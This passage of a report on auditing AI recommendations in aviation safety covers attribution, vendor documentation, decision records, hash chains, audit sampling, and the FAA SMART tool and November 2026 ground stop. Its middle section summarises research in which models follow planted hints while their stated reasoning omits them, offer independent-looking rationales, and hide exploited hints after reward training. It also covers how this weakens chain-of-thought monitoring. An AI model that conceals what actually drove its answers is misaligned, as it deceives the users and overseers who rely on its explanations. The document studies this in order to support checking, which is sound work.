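If vibration is 3 units above normal and temperature 4 degrees above normal, the forecast is 300 − 120 − 20 = 160 hours. Vibration accounts for 120 of the 140 hours lost, so the engineer might check the vibration sensor first. But this breakdown doesn't show why the model subtracts 40 hours for each unit of vibration. If a batch of mislabelled pump removals had raised that figure from 25, the forecast should have been 205 hours, and feature attribution would still attribute most of the lost hours to vibration. Someone would have to check the training records to find the mislabelled removals.

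More complicated models have no such formula to read. Feature-attribution software typically changes the inputs and measures how the output responds, so the result depends on which input values it treats as normal. If vibration and temperature usually rise together, different methods may disagree about how much each contributed to the output.

### When the training data is undisclosed

An operator can't do most of this with a model it has bought. Influence functions require the model's weights and training records, and a vendor that sells access through an online service normally provides neither. Some developers publish weights, but Quirke and colleagues explain that models such as Llama and Qwen are available only in their final form, without the intermediate versions that MAGIC and SOURCE need. An airline that fine-tuned Qwen on its own crew reports could use these methods to trace an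 output to those reports, but not to Qwen's earlier training data.

The airline can still learn something from the model's behaviour. It could ask the model about the briefing rule without supplying any documents. If the answer follows an edition that expired two years ago, the airline knows to watch for outdated answers, though not which text the model learned the rule from. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from the airline's own manual, the manual was probably in the training data. Failure to reproduce the passage is very little evidence that the manual was absent.

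To measure accuracy, the airline should use recent internal reports that the vendor can't have seen. Public accident reports are a poor test because the model may have learned from them, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

Vendors often describe their training data only in broad terms. Stoppa and colleagues list several online aviation chatbots, including Aviation-GPT, that developers fine-tuned from GPT on material such as regulations, maintenance manuals and weather publications. An airline can learn from this what kinds of documents the developers used, but not which editions. Stoppa and colleagues add that no dedicated open-source measures exist for aviation LLMs, so people judge them by general benchmarks, on which a model could score well even if it had learned an outdated maintenance limit.

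Better documentation would help. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, distinguishes between documentation of datasets, models and whole systems. Dataset documentation covers sources, intended use and limitations, among other things, while model documentation also covers how the data affected the model. NIST left out systems because there is less research on how to document them, so the proposed templates would not cover the runway assistant's search settings or how it combines its models. The outline concerns public documents, but says an organisation may also prepare a fuller version to share privately with customers or oversight bodies, which an airline should ask for before it buys.

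Such documents can replace record-by-record tracing when an operator wants to know whether a model suits its operation. Suppose a vendor states that it trained its failure predictor on records of 12,000 pump removals on jets at nine airlines. A turboprop operator can see that the data doesn't cover its aircraft. Deleting records could not have revealed this gap, because that method only tests the effect of records that are in the data.

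But the same document can't show whether yesterday's warning depended on one mislabelled removal among the 12,000. To find out, the vendor would have to retrain the model without that removal and report the result. The operator would have to trust that report unless an independent auditor could repeat the test.

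## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its recommendation

Few vendors would retrain a failure predictor to explain one warning to one customer, but users can simply ask an LLM for an explanation. If the analyst asks the runway assistant why it recommended a crew briefing, she gets several plausible sentences within seconds. Many recent LLMs also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both kinds of text are stated reasoning. The model generates them the same way it generates the recommendation, and neither is a log of the computation behind the answer.

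### Justification and explanation

A justification gives reasons that would support an answer, while an explanation gives the reasons that produced it. If an engineer inspects a pump because her manager told her to, and only afterwards notices that its vibration was high, the vibration justifies the inspection but doesn't explain it.

The same can happen with the runway assistant. Suppose the analyst had typed, "What stands out at this airport? The head of flight operations thinks we need a briefing on late runway changes." The assistant recommends the briefing and cites 14 crew reports. The reports exist and support a briefing. But if the mention of her opinion would have led the assistant to recommend the briefing even without the reports, they don't explain the recommendation. The head of flight operations may well then take the recommendation for independent confirmation of her opinion,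 when her opinion prompted it.

A justification is enough for her to decide whether crews need the briefing, because she can check the reports herself. But she needs an explanation to judge whether the assistant would have noticed a different hazard, or to find out why it made a mistake.

Researchers often treat stated reasoning as an explanation anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) found this in about a quarter of the papers it examined, and in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

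An airline may not see the steps the model wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw steps from a provider's summary of them and from the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can omit hesitations and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI returns only summaries of its reasoning models' steps, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the steps in its own console but sends customers' software only a cryptographic signature.

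### Planting a hint

Researchers can't read an LLM's reasons directly, but they can add a reason of their own and see whether the model mentions it. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
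4. Count how often the stated reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging the answer choices in the worked examples so that the correct ones followed a pattern of positions. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a lot from task to task.

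Those models were not trained to reason at length. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test two models that were. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that study's results and extends the experiment to 12 models with public weights. Young used 498 exam questions, and a written hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The table includes six of his models.

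| Model | Study | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

The two acknowledgment rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ widely. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention, and he suggests that a model update and a looser criterion may also have contributed. The criterion matters a great deal, so a "faithfulness" percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. For the professor hint, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% when an LLM judge assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. It was 97.3% under a second method, which accepted any mention of the professor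 and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges.

The experiment can also make accurate reasoning look misleading. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance, not because of a hint that the reasoning should have mentioned.

The differences between hints are more useful to an airline than the ranking of models. The models mentioned a hint least often (35.5%) when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and next least often when it came from a professor. They mentioned it 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key. An analyst in a safety department could easily paste last quarter's recommendation or a manager's opinion into a prompt, and these resemble the two kinds of hint that the models mentioned least.

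Young also searched for keywords in the models' reasoning steps and final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning steps mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this wide suggests that someone who reads only the final recommendation will miss most influences of this kind.

All these experiments used planted hints and exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, at fairly low rates. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for open-ended safety recommendations.

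### When the answer depends on the written steps

Copying a professor's answer takes no working out, so the model has little need to write anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) argues that this makes the usual experiment a poor guide to harder tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's experiment using maths problems that the models could not solve or guess on their own, and added clues of varying difficulty. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others required several steps of arithmetic or solving a puzzle hidden in an email.

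When the models could not use a clue without written reasoning, they almost always either showed the steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three doubtful cases in 21,272 runs. The models often did not mention trivial clues, but another LLM that read the reasoning identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs that didn't. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. METR also tested only models from 2025.

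In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. All of them followed simple hints without mentioning them, though the effect ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. When hints needed calculation, no model exceeded its normal rate by more than about 5 points, but this may only mean that the models couldn't or didn't decode the hints.

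Stated reasoning can also be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every LLM tested helped other models predict that LLM's behaviour, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

This suggests that an analyst should read the runway assistant's reasoning mainly to find errors in its working. Claim 3, for example, says that approaches with a late runway change were unstable more often. If the assistant had to compare two rates to support that claim, its steps might show that it never had a count of stable approaches. The reasoning is much less useful for judging whether the manager's opinion influenced the recommendation, because the assistant could follow that opinion without working through any steps.

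As models improve, they also need written steps for fewer tasks. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a reader can learn substantially less from the model's reasoning than from that of earlier models. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had affected its answer. Most of the drop occurred because Astra's reasoning was shorter, and sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, Astra still scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer, and in several test sets it largely closed.

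In two test sets, a gap remained even for longer reasoning. In one of them, a set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This closely resembles the problem of the manager's opinion. However, Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. So although the reasoning was more open than the answer in Young's keyword counts, it isn't safe to assume that it always is.

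When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could still do many more tasks than earlier models. If METR is right that written steps are most informative when a model needs them, operators can rely on those steps for fewer tasks. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion in its *Safety overview* (2026) and calls for auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what three leading developers publish. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still considers the model's reasoning legible. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in more powerful models. None of the three developers reports a full set of faithfulness tests.

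A full set would need more than hints. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning can mislead, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Hint experiments can detect this.
- The model needs the space that the written steps provide, but the words don't match the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the steps and checking whether the answers get worse.
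- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers reword the steps without changing their meaning and look for a drop in performance.

High scores for readability settle none of this. They show only that a person can follow the text.

### Causes assigned to accident reports

Safety analysts also use models to assign causes to the accidents described in reports. One common scheme for this is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts human errors and the conditions behind them into fixed categories. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) describes an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to assign HFACS categories to accidents in the NTSB's database.

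A model can assign the right category for a bad reason. Suppose a report contains the phrase "the pilot elected to continue" into poor visibility, and the model labels this a "decision error". An investigator chose the same label because the pilot had a forecast and a clear alternative. If the model's label changes when someone replaces "elected to continue" with "continued", the model was relying on the word "elected". Comparing the model's labels with experts' labels would not reveal this, and training might not fix it if the developer rewards only the right category. In Anthropic's 2025 study, when models were trained in a way that taught them to exploit hints for a reward, the hints were mentioned in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

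The NTSB study by Nanyonga and colleagues comes closer to testing reasons, because the models had to state which factor contributed to which event. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of proposed relations that were right with the share of the reviewers' relations that the model found. SmolLM2 and the larger Qwen3-8B were both much better at naming the safety concepts in a report than at connecting them correctly. SmolLM2's best score for relations was 6.95%, against 32.27% for concepts. Qwen3-8B scored 34.62% for relations and 51.37% for concepts on its 35 narratives.

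Xiang and colleagues' system did far better, with at least 95% of the causes it extracted matching the source text. However, as Nanyonga and colleagues point out, it also read the investigators' statements of probable cause. It could therefore have repeated conclusions that people had already reached. New crew reports don't include such statements, so the result doesn't show how well the system would find causes by itself. Neither study tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that affected its output.

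### Rules, queries and calculations

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by having ordinary software produce the result instead of a model. Zhang and colleagues' diversion tool ranked airports by criteria that pilots could see and edit. Those criteria explain the ranking because the software used them to calculate it.

An LLM can still help by translating a question into code. Young describes one such design, Faithful CoT, in which the model writes a short program and a separate interpreter runs it to get the answer. For claim 3, the runway assistant would write a query that counts stable and unstable approaches, with and without a late runway change. With the earlier invented figures, the software would return a ratio of 4.3 between the two rates of instability, a number fully explained by the query and the data.

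They don't explain why the LLM wrote that query. For example, it had to decide how late a change must be to count as "late", and a limit of 15 minutes instead of 10 could alter the ratio. The analyst can at least see that choice and try another. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. The step from a ratio of 4.3 to "brief the crews" is that kind of reasoning.

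### Arguments with separately checked steps

The operator can write out the argument for the part that software can't calculate and check each step, regardless of how the model reached its conclusion. Safety engineers already do this in safety cases, which connect a claim such as "this system is acceptably safe" to narrower claims and the evidence for each.

Li and colleagues propose marking every step as supported, unsupported or assumed. They designed the labels for claims about how well people can oversee a model, but the labels also suit the runway recommendation.

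| Step in the argument | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late runway changes happen at this airport | Supported | 14 crew reports describe them |
| Approaches are unstable more often after a late change | Unsupported | The assistant cited no stable approaches |
| The late change causes the instability | Assumed | A sudden wind shift could cause both |
| Reprogramming the flight management system is the main difficulty | Unsupported | Only 5 of the 14 reports support it |
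| A briefing would help crews cope | Assumed | Nobody has tried one |

The recommendation depends on two assumed steps that the assistant did not state. A reader checking its reasoning for errors could easily miss them. Air traffic data could show whether the second step is true. The analyst could also drop the fourth step and recommend a more general briefing. Otherwise, the conclusion would depend on both assumptions being true, and the head of flight operations could decide whether to accept them.

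Another LLM may not be able to do this checking reliably. Li and colleagues tested LLM checking on analyses of software security, which also depend on several conditions holding at once. Three LLMs acted as a jury and saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. When the researchers required quoted evidence for each condition, the jury accepted almost no analyses. The study used small samples from a different field, but its results give a safety department good reason to have people check the most important steps.

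### Altering one piece of evidence

A structured argument tests the justification for a recommendation, but to test the explanation, the analyst can change one piece of evidence and run the assistant again. This is similar to the removal test for citations, except that it checks whether the whole recommendation depends on the assistant's stated reason.

Suppose the assistant's stated reason is that 14 crews had a runway change late in the approach. The analyst makes a test copy of those reports in which every change came 30 minutes before landing. She edits any other sentence that contradicts this and checks that no summary or label still describes the change as late. She also writes a second version of the question without the manager's opinion. She runs each combination of reports and question 40 times and counts how often the assistant recommends a briefing on late runway changes. The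 results are invented.

| | Question includes the manager's opinion | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Reports describe late changes | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Reports describe early changes | 33 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

When the question is neutral, altering the reports reduces the number of recommendations from 31 to 4, a drop of 68 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 52 to 83), so the assistant passes the test. When the question includes the manager's opinion, the same alteration makes almost no difference.

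Either the crew reports or the opinion in the question was usually enough to produce the recommendation, so stated reasoning that mentions only the reports is incomplete rather than invented. An analyst who tested only the original question might miss this and conclude that the assistant ignores the reports. The airline controls the question and can fix the problem by leaving the opinion out.

Here too, she should repeat each run, because a model's explanations can vary from run to run along with its answers, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so either all the runs should include that request or none should. As a control, she should make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the crews' remarks about the hotel. If that edit also cut the recommendations to 4, the assistant would be reacting to the editing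 and not to the timing of the runway changes.

A pass is good evidence that the timing influenced the recommendation, for this model version, this question and these records. It doesn't show how the timing did so, because the assistant may have matched the phrase "late change" to similar text from its training without any step about the crews' workload. A pass also doesn't rule out other influences, as the example of the manager's opinion shows, or establish that the reports are true. The assistant would respond just as strongly to the report from the captain who was mistaken about when the controller changed the runway.

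A failure is harder to interpret. The drop from 36 to 33 is consistent with either no effect or a real effect of more than 20 points, and the analyst may have missed another copy of the same evidence.

The analyst can ask the assistant what would have changed its recommendation, then test the answer. If it answers "fewer than five such reports", she can remove ten of the 14 and check whether the recommendation changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks like this and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the data. An airline therefore can't rely on another operator's results, and should repeat its own tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

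## Keeping a record that an auditor can check

In July, the analyst could alter the crew reports and rerun the assistant because she still had the reports, the question and the model. An auditor who arrives the following February has only what the airline kept. Every later check therefore depends on the decision record, which is the stored account of one recommendation, from its inputs to the decision a person made about it.

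### The fields, filled in

Here is a record for the runway recommendation. As before, the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 217, drafted 14 July 2026, 09:12 UTC | Software |
| Inputs | Pointers to the 180 crew reports and the FDM log, with copies of everything the LLM read | Software |
| Data and index versions | Report index built 1 July, FDM limits edition 7, operations manual revision 12 | Software |
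| Models and settings | Classifier version 4 with its file's digest, threshold 0.6; the LLM's dated version and settings | Software |
| Prompt | The standing instructions, then "What stands out at this airport?" | Software |
| Retrieved passages | 14 crew reports, 62 FDM events with the query that found them, one manual paragraph | Software |
| Output | The unedited draft with its five claims | Software |
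| Checks run | Claims 1, 2 and 5 confirmed, claims 3 and 4 failed; 60 of the other 166 reports read, no more runway changes found | Analyst |
| Reviewer | The analyst, through her own login | Software |
| Decision | Accepted with changes on 21 July by the head of flight operations; claims 3 and 4 removed | Manager |
| Reason | "Fourteen crews met this in six months and a briefing is cheap. We don't know that it will reduce unstable approaches." | Manager |
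| Later outcome | Added 1 February 2027: 55 unstable approaches from August to January, too close to the earlier 62 to judge | Analyst |

A pointer takes almost no space but works only while the original system keeps the item unchanged. A copy (a snapshot) is safer but puts confidential text in another place. The airline can compromise, as in the table, by copying what the LLM read and pointing to the rest.

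The Flight Safety Foundation wants users to be able to accept, modify or reject an AI recommendation, and the record's decision field should offer the same choices. Rejected recommendations need records too. If a manager rejects a warning about a pump and the pump later fails, an investigator will want to know what information she saw and why she rejected the warning.

SayFlight would record much more about the human decision, including the signals the person noticed, the options they considered, the time pressure and any dissent. It argues that junior staff could learn from these records how an experienced colleague reasoned. This much detail could be worthwhile for a decision to ground a fleet, but two honest sentences from the manager are probably enough for a crew briefing.

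### An auditor works backwards

In February, the auditor picks the briefing that pilots now read. It carries the number 217, so he opens record 217 and traces the briefing back to its source.

1. He confirms that the login belongs to the head of flight operations alone, and that she has the authority to accept this level of risk.
2. He compares the draft with the accepted text. Claims 3 and 4 have gone, which matches the checks.
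3. He looks at how the analyst did those checks. According to the access log, she opened the 60 extra reports in 50 minutes, when careful reading would take about three hours. He rereads ten of them and finds one in which the controller "gave us the left one at ten miles". She had missed a late runway change.
4. He repeats the search for crew reports and gets 183, not 180. The index date explains the difference, because three reports about flights at the end of June arrived on 2 July.
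5. He runs the saved text of the reports through version 4 of the classifier and gets the same 14 labels.
6. He asks the gatekeeper, who can connect reports to flights, to confirm that the 14 flights exist. He never learns the pilots' names.

Every link in the record is sound, but the auditor has found that a check was done poorly. Claim 1 should read "at least 15 reports", and the analyst's sample no longer gives any assurance about the remaining 106. The briefing is still justified, because more runway changes only strengthen the case for it. If the record had contained only a signature and the word "reviewed", the auditor would have had no reason to reread anything.

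### What a hash chain can reveal

The auditor also has to consider whether someone tidied up the record afterwards. A hash chain makes later changes visible. For each new entry, software calculates a digest from the entry's text and the digest of the previous entry:

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is the function that computes the digest, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. Suppose entry 217 has the digest 7c1e (real digests are much longer), which is used to calculate the digest of entry 218. Someone later changes "claims 3 and 4 failed" in entry 217 to "all claims confirmed". An auditor who recomputes the digests now gets b904 for entry 217, which doesn't match the stored value, and every later digest also fails to match.

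Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every digest from entry 217 onwards, which takes a computer less than a second. They could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The airline should therefore send its newest digest every week to someone it doesn't control, such as its outside auditor. A forger could then avoid detection only by limiting changes to entries made since the last digest was sent.

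A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. If the analyst recorded that she had read 60 reports, the chain can show that nobody has altered her statement since the day she wrote it, but not that she read them. It also can't show that a recommendation was never entered.

Because any edit breaks the chain, staff have to add corrections as new entries that refer to the old ones. The outcome from February 2027 might be entry 340, with a reference to entry 217. This makes the record a little awkward to read, but it preserves what the manager knew in July and keeps later knowledge out of her reasons.

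### Storing an output and producing it again

The airline needs the stored text to establish what the assistant wrote. Someone has to run the assistant again to find out what it would have written under other conditions, and this may no longer be possible. A vendor that hosts an LLM can retire a version, or change the software around it while keeping the same name. Even with identical weights and settings, hardware may add numbers in a different order, which can change one word and then the text that follows it.

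In the tests with altered reports, the assistant recommended a briefing in 31 of 40 runs when it had the true reports and a neutral question. An auditor who reruns July's question once therefore has a more than one-in-five chance of getting no such recommendation, even if nothing has changed and the record is accurate, so he learns almost nothing from one rerun. If he runs it 40 times and gets 12 recommendations for a briefing, the system has almost certainly changed, but he can conclude this only because the airline kept the result of the original 40 runs.

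It therefore makes sense to replay the steps separately. The classifier and the database queries should give exactly the same results as in July, and if they don't, the record is missing an input or a setting. The auditor can check the LLM's step by comparing the stored draft with the stored passages, even after the vendor has withdrawn the model.

An airline that wants to rerun its LLM years later could choose one with published weights and keep a copy of them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 20 billion weights is about 40 GB. The airline would also have to keep the software that runs the model, and preferably a computer of the same type. I doubt many safety departments need this for crew briefings, but a maintenance organisation that extends inspection intervals on a model's advice might.

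### How many records to check

Nobody can walk back through every record, so auditors take samples. Suppose an auditor chooses 59 recommendations at random and all of them trace fully. If only 95% of the airline's recommendations traced fully, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

and it would be lower still if the true share were below 95%. He can therefore state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the whole trace fully. With 58 records the chance is 0.051, which just misses.

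This test is hard to pass. An airline where 98% of recommendations trace fully would get a sample with no failures only about 30% of the time. If one of the 59 records fails, the auditor can claim with the same confidence only that at least about 92% of recommendations trace fully. Planning a sample of 93 from the start would let him allow one failure and still claim 95%. But if he plans for 59, finds a failure and then adds 34 more records, his confidence in the 95% figure drops to about 92.5%.

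The auditor can check a smaller sample when the airline has made fewer recommendations. If it made 120 in the year, 41 clean ones would justify the same claim, because the auditor would have seen about a third of the total.

The auditor should draw his sample from crew briefings, inspection orders and the minutes of safety meetings, then look for the record behind each recommendation. If he drew it from the decision records, he would miss any recommendation that has no record. At two hours each, 59 recommendations would take him about three weeks. A random sample gives a taxiway note the same weight as an order to replace thirty pumps, so he should check the most consequential recommendations separately.

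### SMART and the ground stop of November 2026

SMART is the FAA's tool for cutting delays and doesn't propose safety actions, but its recommendations raise the same questions and are much harder to keep records for. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based planning layer that predicts traffic flows before flights depart and updates its recommendations throughout the day. It draws on about 200 data streams. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists flight paths, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing among them. Much of this data arrives through FMDS, another new platform. FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (2026) announced that the agency had hired one company, Air Space Intelligence, to deliver both.

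NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that a team near Washington analyses the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which relays them to controllers around the country. Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* cites the FAA's announcement that local leaders can approve or reject them. A decision record would need an entry from each stage, plus the state of some 200 data streams at the moment of the recommendation. If an investigator asks weeks later why a flight waited at the gate at 14:05, the weather forecast as of 14:20 could lead to the wrong answer.

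The published results would be hard to audit too. The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. To check these savings, an auditor would need the route each flight would otherwise have flown. To judge the tool as a whole, the auditor would also need the recommendations that people rejected and those that saved nothing.

#### What happened on 13 November

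The FAA expanded SMART from the Washington area to all 22 of its en route control centers on 10 November 2026. Three days later, radar feeds and communications became unstable at 17 of those centers, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the problem started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic returned at 8:15 p.m. Older equipment was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

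The timing led people to ask whether SMART was involved. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, FAA officials and Air Space Intelligence all denied it. The FAA's stated reason, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, is that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Later evidence points to a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* covers FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's 1 December testimony to a House subcommittee, which was based on a preliminary analysis. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fiber-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through. This caused a flood of messages that spread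 across the network.

L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had configured and placed the router wrongly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also said the router itself was sound. These accounts assign blame differently, but none of them involves SMART. The first failed installation also came almost three weeks before the national expansion.

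It is therefore reasonable to believe that SMART did not cause the outage. As of 2 December, no published finding linked the two, but the public is relying on statements from the organisations involved. The FAA's reason rules out that SMART's output disrupted the control system, but it does not by itself rule out that collecting data for SMART put extra load on a shared network. Air Space Intelligence's denial covers that possibility too, because it includes the company's "integration with FAA and ATC", and nothing published suggests that such a load played a part. The records in this table could establish whether SMART contributed to the outage.

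| Question | Records that would answer it | Public by 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Could SMART put traffic on the network that failed? | A list of its connections, and every change made for the expansion | The FAA's statement that it does not feed the control system directly |
| Did its traffic rise before 3:30 p.m.? | Message counts for each connection from 10 to 13 November | Apparently nothing |
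| Where did the flood start? | Router settings and logs, with synchronised clocks | Preliminary accounts, but no logs |
| What did SMART recommend during the outage, and from what data? | Each recommendation, the age of its data, and the decision at each stage | Apparently nothing |

The fourth question is whether the outage affected SMART, which reverses the usual question. SMART did not affect the outage, but if radar feeds were failing, it might have gone on making recommendations from old data, and a human reviewer would need to know that.

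First suspicions about such failures are often wrong. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that many people feared a cyberattack when another FAA system failed in 2023, but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

#### Validation records

Members of Congress began asking for SMART's test records before the outage. Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, quotes an October letter whose signatories had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, they also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident, and asked about an initial 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began when SMART went into use on 21 September, the national expansion came on day 50 of 90.

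On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive evidence of proper validation, and asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would reply to them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. It may have replied since, and it may have done testing without publishing the records. Representative Rick Larsen, who led the letter, had also led a request in October for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and monitoring. Such an audit could settle far more than additional statements would.

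### Who holds the logs

The ground stop also led to a dispute about records. Duffy told the senators, "I can't get the logs because they own it," as quoted in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris responded that it had given the FAA full access, and it says in KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* that agency officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be accurate if the officials could read the logs there but not take a copy. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to audit the FAA's oversight.

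A senator asked Duffy whether the contract required L3Harris to hand over the logs. Duffy replied that he had not seen the exact language, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*, which relies partly on another outlet's report. The FAA pays L3Harris roughly $1 billion to sustain the network, yet it was still arguing about access 19 days after the outage. An airline that rents an AI assistant should therefore have its access to the logs written into the contract rather than rely on the vendor's goodwill.

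The safest arrangement is for the airline's own software to save each prompt and answer as it passes between the airline and the vendor. Then it doesn't have to ask for them. Some things are visible only to the vendor, however, and the contract should cover those:

- The vendor identifies the exact model version behind each answer and gives notice before changing it.
- After an incident, it stops deleting logs and delivers a copy within a fixed time, in a format that the airline can read.
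- Investigators may interview the vendor's staff. The FAA had been unable to interview the technician in Arkansas.
- The same duties bind any subcontractor, such as the company that hosts the LLM.
- If the contract ends, the airline receives the records before the vendor deletes them.

The contract must also require the vendor to create the logs. Duffy testified that L3Harris lacked adequate equipment to monitor the network. If he is right, some of the evidence that investigators want may never have existed.

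### Storage and deletion

Storing the runway assistant's records costs almost nothing. If each record takes up 2 MB, 600 recommendations fit into 1.2 GB. SMART would need far more storage. If its 200 streams each delivered an average of 50 KB per second (an invented figure), a full copy would grow by 864 GB a day, or about 315 TB a year.

Storing pointers instead of full copies would take much less space. With each recommendation, the system could store the number of the last message it had received from each stream. At 50 bytes per stream, each recommendation would need 10 kilobytes. But the pointers are useful only if the owner of each stream numbers its messages and keeps them, and some owners may overwrite old data within days. The FAA could therefore keep full copies for, say, a month, and longer if someone reports an incident.

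The US retention rule could require an airline to keep the risk assessment for a crew briefing for ten years, but the airline may have promised its pilots to delete their reports much sooner. It can do both if the hash chain contains only a digest of each report, calculated from the text plus a long random number. The airline can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain, and nobody can recover the report by guessing its contents. After the deletion, an auditor can still see that the recommendation used 14 reports, but can no longer check whether they supported it. The analyst's notes on her checks are then the best evidence left, which is another reason to write them properly.

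### Small operators

For small and medium-sized organisations, Flight Safety Foundation puts more weight on clear ownership, openness about where they use AI, and human validation than on sophisticated AI skills. Their records can be simple too. Suppose a charter airline with six aircraft makes 20 recommendations a year. Its safety manager could keep one folder per recommendation, containing the question, the answer, the cited documents, and a one-page form for the checks, the decision and the reason. Emailing a digest of the folder each month to someone outside the company would give much of the protection against undetected changes that a hash chain provides. An auditor could check all 20 recommendations in about a week, so would not need to sample.

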